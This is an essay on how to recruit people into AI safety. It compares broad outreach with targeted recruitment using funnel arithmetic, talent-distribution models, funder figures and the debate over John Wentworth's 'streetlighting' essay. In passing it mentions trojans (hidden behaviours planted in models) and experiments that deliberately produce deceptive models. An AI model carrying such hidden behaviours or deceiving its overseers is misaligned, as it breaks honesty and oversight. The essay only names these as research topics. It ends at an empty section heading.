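# Broad awareness or targeted recruitment: how to find people to work on AI safety

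## The two strategies and how people enter AI safety

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its technical branches include alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and evaluations, which test what a model can and will do. Other people in the field advise governments, study policy or campaign for regulation. Still others do field-building, which is work to increase the number and quality of people in a research field. Some funders call it capacity building. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, field-builders write and teach courses, match newcomers with mentors, manage researchers, organise conferences, run student groups and shared offices, make videos and podcasts,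 and hand out grants.

People who want the field to grow disagree about how to find new members. Some favour broad outreach, which means communicating with a large audience not chosen for ability or prior interest. They expect suited people, those who would do useful work in the field if they entered it, to be spread too widely for recruiters to identify them all beforehand. So they would tell everyone and sort those who respond. Others favour targeted recruitment, in which a recruiter approaches a group chosen in advance for ability, training or prior interest. They think the problems are so hard that few people can make progress on them, and that most of those few have already shown some sign of this ability. Much of the disagreement depends on how people actually get from first hearing of AI risk to working on it.

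### One person's way in

Ines, an imagined software engineer, first hears about AI safety in a video that a friend sends her. Over the next few weeks she reads about it, starting with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. She then takes an online course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and applies to research programmes, where newcomers work for some months under an experienced supervisor. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs one in which fellows spend three months on a governance research project. *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (GovAI, 2025) describes it as open both to people early in their careers and to established professionals new to the subject. Ines has no doctorate, but Larkin (2026) found in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that most of the programmes open to outsiders state that they require neither a PhD nor earlier publications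 in machine learning. She wins a place, does well, and is hired by a safety organisation.

Most people who try to enter AI safety do not end up working in it. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, reports having spent the last few months of 2026 applying for short research posts in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". Field-builders describe the steps from hearing about a field to working in it as a funnel, with people lost at each step. The conversion rate is the share of people at one step who reach a chosen later step. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people watch Ines's video, 1,000 of them read further, 100 take the course, 10 join a research programme and 4 find jobs. The conversion rate from course to programme is then 10%, and the rate from video to job is 0.004%. A conversion rate therefore means little unless the two steps are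 stated.

It also doesn't settle whether Ines would have entered the field without the video or the course. The counterfactual effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This can be much smaller than the number of participants who later join the field. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles, a conversion rate of about 14%. 80,000 Hours then assumes that the course made each of those 1,000 around 10% more likely to join the field, and credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is assumed for the sake of argument and has not been measured.

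At some steps of the funnel Ines decides for herself whether to go on, and at others somebody decides for her. Four terms describe the second kind of step:

- The base rate is the share of suited people in a group before any selection. It may be tiny among the viewers of a video and much higher among, say, doctoral students in machine learning.
- A false positive is an unsuited person whom a selection test lets through.
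- Adversarial selection is the tendency of a valued programme to attract people who learn to meet its criteria without having what the criteria were meant to detect. If a fellowship becomes a known path to a well-paid job, some applicants will study the application form harder than the subject.
- A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few cases account for a large share of the total. 80,000 Hours thinks talent is often like this, with top performers considerably more productive than their peers. If so, one exceptional recruit can be worth more than a roomful of adequate ones, and a headcount is a poor measure of success.

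### Who hears, and who gets in

Choosing between a broad and a targeted strategy involves two decisions. A field-builder decides who will hear about an opportunity and, separately, whom to admit. Each decision can be broad or selective, which gives four combinations. For example, an open call that admits one applicant in twenty is broad at the first step and selective at the second.

| | Takes nearly everyone who comes | Takes few |
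|---|---|---|
| **Anyone may hear of it** | *AI 2027*, the 80,000 Hours Podcast | The IAPS policy fellowship |
| **A chosen group hears of it** | Open meetings of a university group | An institute for top mathematicians |

Anyone can listen to a podcast or read an online scenario, and people select themselves by losing interest or continuing. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, takes a partly similar approach. *Field Building Projects* lists lowering barriers to entry and producing educational material that encourages newcomers among the organization's aims.

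The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also invites applications from anyone, then selects among them. According to 80,000 Hours, one round of its three-month fellowship drew thousands of applications. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, works in a similar way. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes its admission rate as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Programmes like these cause a good deal of confusion because supporters of either strategy can count them as examples of their own. They admit few people, but many of their alumni might never have applied if the organisers had invited only people they already had in mind.

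A student group takes the opposite course. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, for example, recruits on one campus. When such a group holds open meetings, any student can take part, but the group still benefits from selection it didn't do itself, because Harvard's admissions office has already chosen the students for other reasons.

The last combination has a recent and fairly pure example. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an update from the largest funder of AI safety work, announces an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The intended audience is small, and few people could take up a place. The Anthropic Residency, a paid research placement of six weeks to six months, nearly fits the combination too. Larkin's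 public map lists it, but Anthropic, the AI company that runs it, intends it for established technical leaders.

A programme can also change its approach halfway. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week course for people who want to found AI safety organisations. The organisers told everyone they knew and posted the announcement "absolutely everywhere". After two days they had five sign-ups, three of them spam. They then went looking for participants themselves, and within days had 30 people they thought excellent and were turning others down. This is one organiser's account, written in relief soon after the search succeeded, and two days is a short trial for any announcement. Some of the 30 may well have seen the early posts. Still, it shows that a wide announcement can bring in very few participants when a course suits few people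 and starts the following week.

### Two meanings of "hard problems"

Advocates of targeted recruitment often want people who already engage with hard problems. They can mean either of two groups, which overlap only a little.

The phrase may refer to people who do difficult technical work in any field, such as cryptographers, theoretical physicists or Tsimerman's mathematicians. Their theorems, papers and prizes are public evidence of their ability, so a recruiter who doesn't know their subject can draw up a reasonable list of names. But this evidence doesn't show whether they care about AI risk, or whether they would be good at working on a problem that nobody has yet stated precisely.

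It may also refer to people who already think about the hardest parts of AI alignment. Membership in this group is judged informally. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of the community forum LessWrong, admits authors who have gained "significant trust" from existing members. Transformer reports that one way to earn that trust is to first post a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong. According to the moderators, working on alignment professionally is not enough, so a person can have a job in the field and still fall outside this second group.

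Insiders also disagree about which problems deserve the description. Braun (2026) wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* in May that he wished the median AI safety researcher were much more ambitious in choosing problems, and he blamed job and funding incentives for the caution. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety research group Redwood Research, replied that he was glad some ambitious work had gone ahead, such as the Alignment Research Center's. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a model computes, had probably been bad for the field overall because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. A recruiter who wants people drawn to the hardest parts of alignment therefore first has to take a side in this dispute.

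The distinction also matters for evidence. A recruiter who approaches an eminent mathematician has to explain the problem from the beginning and may well be turned down. Someone who has spent years on alignment doesn't need the explanation and may lack only a salary or a supervisor. But that person first heard about alignment somewhere, quite possibly in an essay or book written for a general audience. Highly targeted recruitment from the second group can therefore still depend on broad outreach from years before.

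### How large the field is, and who pays for it

The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, from September 2025. McAleese looked for organisations that do AI safety work, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents each devotes to it. He counted about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all, up from 300 and 100 in his estimate for 2022. No later count of the same kind seems to exist, but if the number of technical staff kept growing at the fitted rate of 21% a year, it would have reached roughly 750 by September 2026.

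The total is less reliable than it looks. McAleese agreed with a commenter that he had really counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics and others who do safety work under a different label. The list also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, though a staff member there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

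Other figures suggest that the omissions matter more. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers accepted at leading AI conferences, found 34 AI safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). That is a lot of papers for 600 people, not all of whom publish at conferences. BlueDot counts nearly 1,000 of its former students in full-time AI safety roles, probably including jobs that McAleese's list misses. Otherwise, BlueDot would have taught almost everyone in a field that had 1,100 people a few months earlier. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies to suggest that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. We can say little with confidence beyond that the field has more than a thousand people.

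Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations that 80,000 Hours cites, expect programmes to train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, and only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. By a loose estimate based on McAleese's growth rate, the organisations on his list add about 130 technical posts a year. Universities and unlisted companies will hire some of the rest, many fellows are students who will return to their degrees, and one person may do two fellowships. Even so, the gap is wide, and it is relevant to the field's absorptive capacity, which is the number of newcomers it can supervise, fund and employ at a given time. Where this capacity is the limit, attracting more applicants mostly increases the number of people waiting for a place.

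Funding for AI safety is growing faster than headcount. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Much of this money pays for research directly, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The best single figure for field-building is the over $150 million that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025, mostly but not entirely for work on AI.

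Other funders are smaller and also expanding. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy at $60 million in 2025 and an expected $350 million in 2026. It also lists an expected $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety the year before. Its entries total around $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Those totals count some money twice, where one funder gives through another, and several of the 2026 entries are guesses. Longview's, for instance, was calculated by doubling the figure for the first half of the year. Funding is still clearly growing, so field-builders have less reason than they did a few years ago to worry about whether anyone will pay the people they find.

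### How the routes in have changed

People first came to AI safety through reading. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and many prominent researchers credit his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer. The community around those essays began on a blog, Overcoming Bias, in about 2006. Rao (2026), a blogger who started at the same time and stayed independent, recalls in *EA Safety* watching it grow into a "powerhouse institutional landscape". Books also spread the ideas, notably *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The field had little presence in universities. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, but the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded the subject as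 "very fringe".

From about 2021, the routes into AI safety became organised. Student groups spread through universities, BlueDot began teaching its courses online, and a few Stanford students started MATS as a part-time project. Prize competitions and forecasting platforms drew in others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2024 ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues observed both, along with the close-knit networks that hold the community together. Those networks still affect who gets in. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier", whereas a stranger from the internet needs checking. The audience has since widened again. Language models have made AI risk a mainstream subject, students now ask university departments to supervise work on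 it, and 80,000 Hours, which became known for written career advice and one-on-one conversations, also makes videos for a mass audience.

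## What simple models of recruitment imply

Suppose an organisation runs a broad campaign to recruit for a research programme. The campaign reaches 1,000,000 people, 100 of them suited to the work (all figures here are invented). If 5% of the suited people and 0.1% of everyone else apply, the organisation gets 5 suited applicants and about 1,000 unsuited ones. It then sets a test, which 80% of the suited applicants and 5% of the rest pass. It admits the 4 suited people and about 50 unsuited people who pass, so only about 7% of its entrants are suited.

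The other organisation writes to a list of 2,000 people, of whom 100 are also suited. Suited people and others both apply at a rate of 5%, so there are 5 suited applicants and 95 others. On the same test, 4 of the suited applicants and about 5 of the others pass, so 46% of the entrants are suited.

The two organisations used an identical test. They got different results because the base rate was 1 in 10,000 for the broad audience and 1 in 20 for the list. A false positive rate of 5% sounds low, but 5% of a thousand applicants is still 50 people. The arithmetic is easiest to follow as odds:

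odds that an entrant is suited = odds in the audience × ratio of application rates × ratio of pass rates

The odds that an entrant is suited are 1/9,999 × 50 × 16, or about 0.08, for the broad campaign and 1/19 × 1 × 16, or about 0.84, for the list. In the broad campaign, self-selection improved the odds fiftyfold, more than the test, which improved them sixteenfold. Organisers know least about the self-selection figure, because nobody can count the suited people who saw the campaign and did nothing. If 1% of unsuited people applied instead of 0.1%, the organisation would admit 500 of them, and fewer than 1% of entrants would be suited. This can happen when a programme becomes prestigious, which is why people at programmes such as MATS worry about adversarial selection.

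A better test would screen out many of the unsuited people the broad campaign admits. If only 0.5% of unsuited applicants pass, the campaign admits 5 of them alongside its 4 suited people, and the suited share rises to 44%. But the organisation has to test about 1,000 applicants, compared with 100 from the list. Strict tests also tend to reject suited people. If the new test passed only 40% of suited applicants, the broad campaign would admit 2 of them and the share would fall to 29%.

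So far the example has favoured targeted recruitment by assuming that the list contains as many suited people as the whole audience of a million. If the broad audience instead contains 400 suited people, the broad campaign admits 16 of them, four times as many as before, and 24% of its entrants are suited at the original test. Someone who cares about the number of good researchers would now prefer the broad campaign, though someone who cares about the average entrant still wouldn't. But people may answer a letter addressed to them more often than an advertisement. If 20% of everyone on the list applied, the targeted organisation would also admit 16 suited people, and 46% of its entrants would still be suited.

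Finally, suppose that each organisation has ten mentors who can each take one newcomer, and that it fills the places at random from those who pass.

| Campaign and test | Suited people who pass | Others who pass | Suited share | Suited people in ten places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, 100 suited, original test | 4 | 50 | 7% | 0.7 |
| Targeted, original test | 4 | 5 | 46% | 4 |
| Broad, 100 suited, stricter test | 4 | 5 | 44% | 4 |
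| Targeted, stricter test | 4 | 0.5 | 89% | 4 |
| Broad, 400 suited, original test | 16 | 50 | 24% | 2.4 |
| Broad, 400 suited, stricter test | 16 | 5 | 76% | 7.6 |

With ten places and the original test, the broad campaign does worse than the list even when it reaches four times as many suited people, because unsuited entrants take up most of the mentors' time. With the stricter test, it does almost twice as well. A broad strategy therefore needs good selection most when supervision is scarce. The case for it also depends on many suited people being ones recruiters would never have thought to list.

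### Why the spread of talent matters

The example treats people as either suited or not. If suited people differ greatly in what they achieve, an organisation may care more about its best entrant than its average one, and a larger pool is more likely to include someone extraordinary. How much a larger pool helps depends on how achievement is distributed.

Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult height. The expected best of 100 people drawn at random is then about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to about 3.2 for 1,000 people and about 3.9 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. A recruiter can do better by starting with a stronger group. If the 1,000 people on a list average one standard deviation above the general population, with the same spread, the expected best of them is about 4.2 standard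 deviations above the population mean, which is higher than for 10,000 people drawn at random.

A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. With a tail exponent of 2, one person in 100 produces at least ten times the minimum, and one in 10,000 produces at least a hundred times the minimum. The best person's expected output grows with the square root of the pool's size, so a tenfold larger pool roughly triples it. It is about 18 times the minimum among 100 people, 56 times among 1,000, and 177 times among 10,000. Even if everyone on a list is twice as productive as average, the best of them is expected to produce less than the best person in a random pool ten times the size.

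These calculations are about people who apply, who in the example were a thousand out of a million. They also assume that the organisation can recognise the best applicant, but real selection is noisier. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, and both follow a normal distribution, the top scorer is on average only half as far above the mean in ability as the best person in the pool. Going from 100 applicants to 1,000 then raises the average ability of the person chosen by less than 0.4 of a standard deviation.

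### How unequal research output is

Scientists' publication records are unequal. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades*, studied 152,043 Polish scientists and their papers from 1992 to 2021. In each six-year period, the most productive 1% wrote about a tenth of the papers, and the most productive 10% wrote nearly half. These shares hardly changed in thirty years. In computer science, probably the closest of their disciplines to technical AI safety, the top 1% wrote 12% of the papers and the top 10% wrote 45% in the latest period. The figures count each paper in full for every co-author, which inflates the output of people who run large teams, and they exclude anyone who published nothing in the period.

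Highly cited work is even more concentrated. In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) found that fewer than 1% of the about 15 million people who published between 1996 and 2011 did so every year. This group wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all the papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations, although some of the credit must belong to co-authors who published less regularly.

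Older rules of thumb make the tail look heavier than it is. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) describes two of them. In 1926 Alfred Lotka concluded that the number of authors with exactly *n* papers is about 1/*n*² of the number with one. The number with at least *n* papers then falls only as 1/*n*, which is a heavier tail than in the Pareto example above. Derek de Solla Price later proposed that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors. Polish computer science had 1,831 publishing scientists in 2016–2021, so by Price's rule about 43 of them should have written half the papers. In fact, the top tenth, about 183 people, wrote 45%.

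More recent studies mostly find something between a bell curve and a power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals* (2020) places papers per author between an exponential curve and a power law. *Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output across fields* (2010), a study of forty years of Slovenian research, finds power laws for the citations of individual papers but mostly log-normal distributions for individual researchers, meaning that the logarithm of their output follows a bell curve. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (2009) fits a log-normal distribution to most authors and a power law to the most prolific. It connects the log-normal pattern with the physicist William Shockley's explanation that a scientist's productivity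 is the product of several factors. On this view, someone who is a little better than average at choosing problems, solving them and writing them up will be much more productive.

The Polish figures fit a log-normal distribution surprisingly well. A log-normal distribution that gives the top tenth 45% of the output also gives the top 1% about 12%, as in Polish computer science. A Pareto distribution with exponent 2 would give these groups 32% and 10%. On that log-normal curve, making the pool ten times larger slightly more than doubles the typical output of its best member. That is a real gain for a broad search, but smaller than the tripling in the Pareto example.

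Unequal output need not mean equally unequal talent. Sociologists of science have long argued that early success brings money, collaborators and attention, which make later success more likely. In *Top performers and top journals*, Kwiek and Roszka (2026) review this idea, called cumulative advantage, and find that the most productive Polish scientists differ from the rest mainly in their access to the most prestigious journals. They see those journals as gatekeepers that help an elite reproduce itself. Their earlier paper cites a test by Larivière and Gingras, who found 4,532 papers that had each appeared in two journals. The copy in the higher-impact journal received twice as many citations. But Kwiek and Roszka note that cumulative advantage can't explain differences among the youngest scientists, who have had no time to build up such advantages, so some of the spread seems to come from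 the scientists themselves.

If researchers differ in productivity mostly because of cumulative advantage, broad recruitment won't produce many more stars, because a field has only so many prominent positions. Targeted recruitment may then be less effective too, since an eminent person who moves to AI safety may leave behind part of what made them productive.

Recruiters also have to spot top performers in advance, which is harder than identifying them afterwards. Kwiek and Roszka cite studies which found that 66% of top French physicists stayed at the top over twelve years, but only 35% of top Italian scientists did over ten. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd note that the top 0.5% of companies in the start-up programme Y Combinator hold over two thirds of the total market value, and ask how far anyone can predict such success. *How much do people differ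 in productivity?* (2021), 80,000 Hours' summary of their review, concludes that the differences can be very important but people often oversell them.

### Awareness, inclination and fidelity

The example at the start of this section covers a single round of recruitment. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models recruitment over decades, as new members go on to recruit others. Cotton-Barratt was writing mainly for the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In his model, each person has some awareness of a movement and some inclination towards it. Publicity raises awareness among many people, while advocacy reaches fewer people but makes them more favourable. People who know about the movement and favour it become members, and those who know about it and are hostile become opponents.

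Whether broad awareness or targeted recruitment works better depends on where the movement is heading. If it will reach a fixed size whatever anyone does, recruiting people early only brings the growth forward. The benefit is then the gap between eventual and current size multiplied by the time saved. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will end up with 100,000. Ten extra recruits advance everything by a day, which is worth 90,000 person-days of work, or about 25 years for each recruit. Each recruit would be worth only 2.5 years if the movement will stop at 20,000, but 2,500 years if it will reach ten million. In cases like these he generally favours publicity, because recruiters can change only how fast the movement grows.

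The answer changes if a campaign can affect the final size. Suppose the same movement of 10,000 people will grow to a million, and a controversial stunt brings in 300 recruits but puts off 1% of everyone who might ever join. That 1% is 100 people at the movement's current size, fewer than the stunt brings in, but 10,000 at full size. Twenty years after growth levels off, the stunt has prevented more than twice as much work as it added. Small changes in attitude can also make a movement much larger. In a population of about a billion with normally distributed attitudes, lowering the threshold for joining from 3.8 to 3.7 standard deviations above the mean adds 35,000 people to a movement of 72,000.

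Cotton-Barratt concluded that effective altruists should generally prefer advocacy. He called his dollar estimates "basically pulled out of my head", so his reasoning is more useful than his numbers. However, he thinks raising awareness matters more than improving inclination if early work is much more valuable than late work. In AI safety, people who expect very powerful AI within a few years therefore have some reason to accept a bit of controversy to raise awareness faster. But the same urgency is also a reason to do the research now rather than recruit others to do it later.

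The model also assumes that a movement grows mainly through its own members. Cotton-Barratt warned that a recruit is worth much less if growth comes from outside, such as from a new technology. AI safety is close to that situation, since 80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to the surge of interest that language models caused. Cotton-Barratt also suspected that a lack of credible direct work was limiting attention to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. He therefore thought that visibly useful research might attract more people than promotion would.

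In 2017 he added a foreword saying that his model, one of the best-known models of movement growth, had left out the extra effort larger movements spend on communication and coordination. Because of that effort, doubling a movement's size may produce much less than double the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute. He wrote that for some problems the ideal community might include as many as possible of the people best placed to help and few others, so it could be quite small. This is close to the case for targeted recruitment.

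The Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that supports the movement, had by then adopted a related idea. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) compares the spread of ideas to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it goes round the room. Fidelity is how much of the original message survives. The paper judges a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much nuance it allows, whether the setting is one where people might change their minds, and whether the speaker gets feedback. Long conversations do well on all four criteria, while political arguments on Twitter do badly.

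Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income. Its advocates had argued for it in detail, including in a fifteen-page philosophy paper that considered who would otherwise take the job, but newspapers turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan feared that coverage like this made people aware of effective altruism without making them like it. The Centre moved away from mass media towards books, podcasts, conferences and local groups. Its later summary, *Models of Community Building*, recommends increasing awareness and inclination together rather than awareness alone.

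Vaughan offered examples and no measurements, so we can't tell from this work how many good people a bad headline drives away. In the worked example, if a garbled message halved the application rate among suited people and doubled it among the rest, the broad campaign would admit 2 suited people and 100 others, and the suited share would drop from 7% to 2%. But fidelity does not settle the choice between broad and targeted recruitment, because a book or a three-hour podcast can reach a large audience and keep most of the detail, while a hasty email to a famous mathematician may keep very little. Distortion also does less harm to some ideas than to others. Someone who hears only that AI could be dangerous has missed most of the argument but may still look for the rest.

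### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models that put numbers on particular programmes. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines it as a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at peak productivity. The scientist works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. To value a participant, the modellers multiply the following quantities for each year and add them up over sixty years:

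research time × type of researcher × ability × relevance of the topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI

The programme's benefit is the difference between the estimates with and without it. A professor counts as ten research scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a research scientist. Each year of delay makes research worth 20% less.

Their simplest illustration is an imaginary $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years, which gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student. Without the programme, they would all have worked on topics irrelevant to safety, so the benefit is 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars. The modellers then applied the full method to four kinds of student programme and, in a companion analysis, to three events for professionals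 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For comparison, they estimated the value of paying an unusually able researcher to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
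| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Paying one research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

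The modellers estimated that a party for machine-learning researchers is about 200 times as cost-effective as a university group. The party cost only about $15 per guest, many guests were professors, and the modellers assumed that attending would make each guest's later research very slightly more relevant to safety. That assumption is the weak point, because it came from the impressions of people with experience of the programmes, and nobody had compared the guests' research before and after. A reader on LessWrong asked how the modellers had arrived at it and was not satisfied with the answer. The modellers also pointed out that a party can't be scaled up the way a prize or a workshop can.

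The student estimates depend on similar judgements, and the modellers describe most of their assumptions as first guesses. They did not discuss the Atlas figures with that programme's main organisers. The estimates also depend heavily on how relevant one thinks a research topic is. Replacing one plausible view with another could change a programme's estimated value a thousandfold. By comparison, the modellers assumed that participants' average ability in the student programmes was between 0.9 and 1.5 times the norm. They accepted that researchers' publication records might differ by several orders of magnitude, but doubted that anyone could predict such differences in advance. If they are right, a recruiter may gain more by influencing what people work on than by finding slightly more able people.

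The discount rate matters most for the choice between students and professionals. At 20% a year, one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might be finishing a doctorate. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because later researchers will have more advanced models to study, a year today is worth less than a quarter of a year then. The modellers preferred a 20% discount rate because early researchers can shape a small field, and thought even 30% plausible. Among the student programmes, the university group ties for last at very low discount rates but ranks first at very high ones, because it includes doctoral students, who start producing research sooner.

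All seven programmes recruit from fairly narrow groups, such as students at a top university or people at a specialist conference. The estimates are therefore more useful for choosing which group to target than for deciding whether to target at all. People who make videos for a mass audience value their work with a different formula, based on how many minutes viewers watch.

### The multiplier argument

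All these models assume that recruiting is worth the time it takes away from research. The usual defence is the multiplier argument, which Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, sets out in an essay on capacity building. Suppose you spend a few hours persuading an equally talented friend to take up direct work, such as research or policy, for life. Your friend's career will probably achieve far more than you would have achieved by spending those hours on direct work yourself. If you then return to your own work, you will have almost doubled your lifetime impact.

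Bergal says the argument depends on how good your own direct work would have been and on whether you can persuade people as talented as you are. She thinks there is strong evidence that you can, mainly because of what people in the field say influenced their careers. She also believes that many recent hires at research and policy organisations would do more good by starting or shaping field-building projects. Her team funds such projects, so she knows the work well but also has a stake in it.

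The argument also has some less visible premises. The friend would not have joined anyway. There has to be a job for the friend, and taking it must not simply displace somebody equally good. The work has to be beneficial and come soon enough to matter. If the critical period is the next few years, the argument is therefore weaker for a first-year student than for an experienced engineer. Somebody also eventually has to do the research, since a field in which everyone only recruits achieves nothing.

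BlueDot's record shows how much these premises can matter. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot's team of seven with nearly 100 careers, assuming that its courses raised the chance of joining by 10%. If half of the recruits displaced someone just as good, and recruits are on average half as productive as the BlueDot staff would have been as researchers, the total falls to about 25 careers, which is still a lot for seven people. If the courses also raised the chance of joining by only 1%, it falls to about 2.5. That could still be a good return on the few years that the seven have spent so far, but it would be a poor return on seven whole careers.

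The friend in Bergal's example is as talented as the person persuading them, which matters a lot if talent is heavy-tailed. In Polish computer science, the top 1% of researchers write 12% of the papers, or twelve times the average per person. If those shares reflected real differences in useful work, a top researcher who gave up a whole career to recruit would need to bring in twelve average researchers to break even, while an average researcher would need only one. The top researcher could also break even by recruiting one equally productive person, which is why people who believe in a heavy tail care so much about whom a recruiter reaches.

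## The argument for recruiting people used to very hard problems

In his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the field should recruit physicists, or people with about the same technical skill, instead of the science undergraduates who he believed made up most of its newcomers. The essay started a long argument on LessWrong. Two readers who later reviewed it gave it −4 and +4 points.

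Wentworth begins with the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He uses "streetlighting" to mean choosing research because it is easy, when humanity's survival depends on something else. He takes it as given that most alignment researchers do this, though many of his readers deny it, and links to other essays for the evidence. He apologises to the researchers he is about to insult, then offers an explanation for why they do it.

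### Why easy problems keep their researchers

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets some small, tangible results, so he stays, and funders keep paying him because they can see those results but can't easily measure whether he has made anyone safer. If this happens to enough newcomers, most of those who remain will be working on easy problems.

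Wentworth points out that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. He thinks AI companies choose among theories in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to powerful AI, and also needs a safety strategy, will prefer the expert whose views are easiest to reconcile with racing. The reviewer who gave the essay −4 accepted little of it besides this point about companies.

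That reviewer thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting was sensible prioritisation. If a hard problem matters ten times as much as an easy one, but a newcomer is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, the newcomer should choose the easy one. Wentworth can resist this conclusion only if the easy problem is worth almost nothing, which is what he thinks of most current work.

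Leo Gao, another researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. By his estimate, at least 90% of NeurIPS papers contribute nothing towards general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth accepted the proportion but complained that in alignment the most popular work is poor too, so the field rewards the wrong things. Gao answered that popularity had also been a bad guide to quality in AI more broadly, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how models improve with scale.

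The two found that they partly agreed. Wentworth said that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected it to have. But he dismissed most work on overseeing AI systems that outperform their supervisors, and most experiments that deliberately produce deceptive models to study them. He didn't think the results would help align an AI much smarter than people. The dispute is about how well findings from today's models will apply to later ones, so data on recruitment can't settle it.

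Alice's decision also drew criticism from a commenter who pointed out that nobody had proved her problem unsolvable, so she might have stopped at the first obstacle. Another commenter worried about people who refuse to give up. Leading theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so these people may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed method. The commenter guessed that such persistence had harmed the field about as much as streetlighting.

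### Turning away from a hard problem

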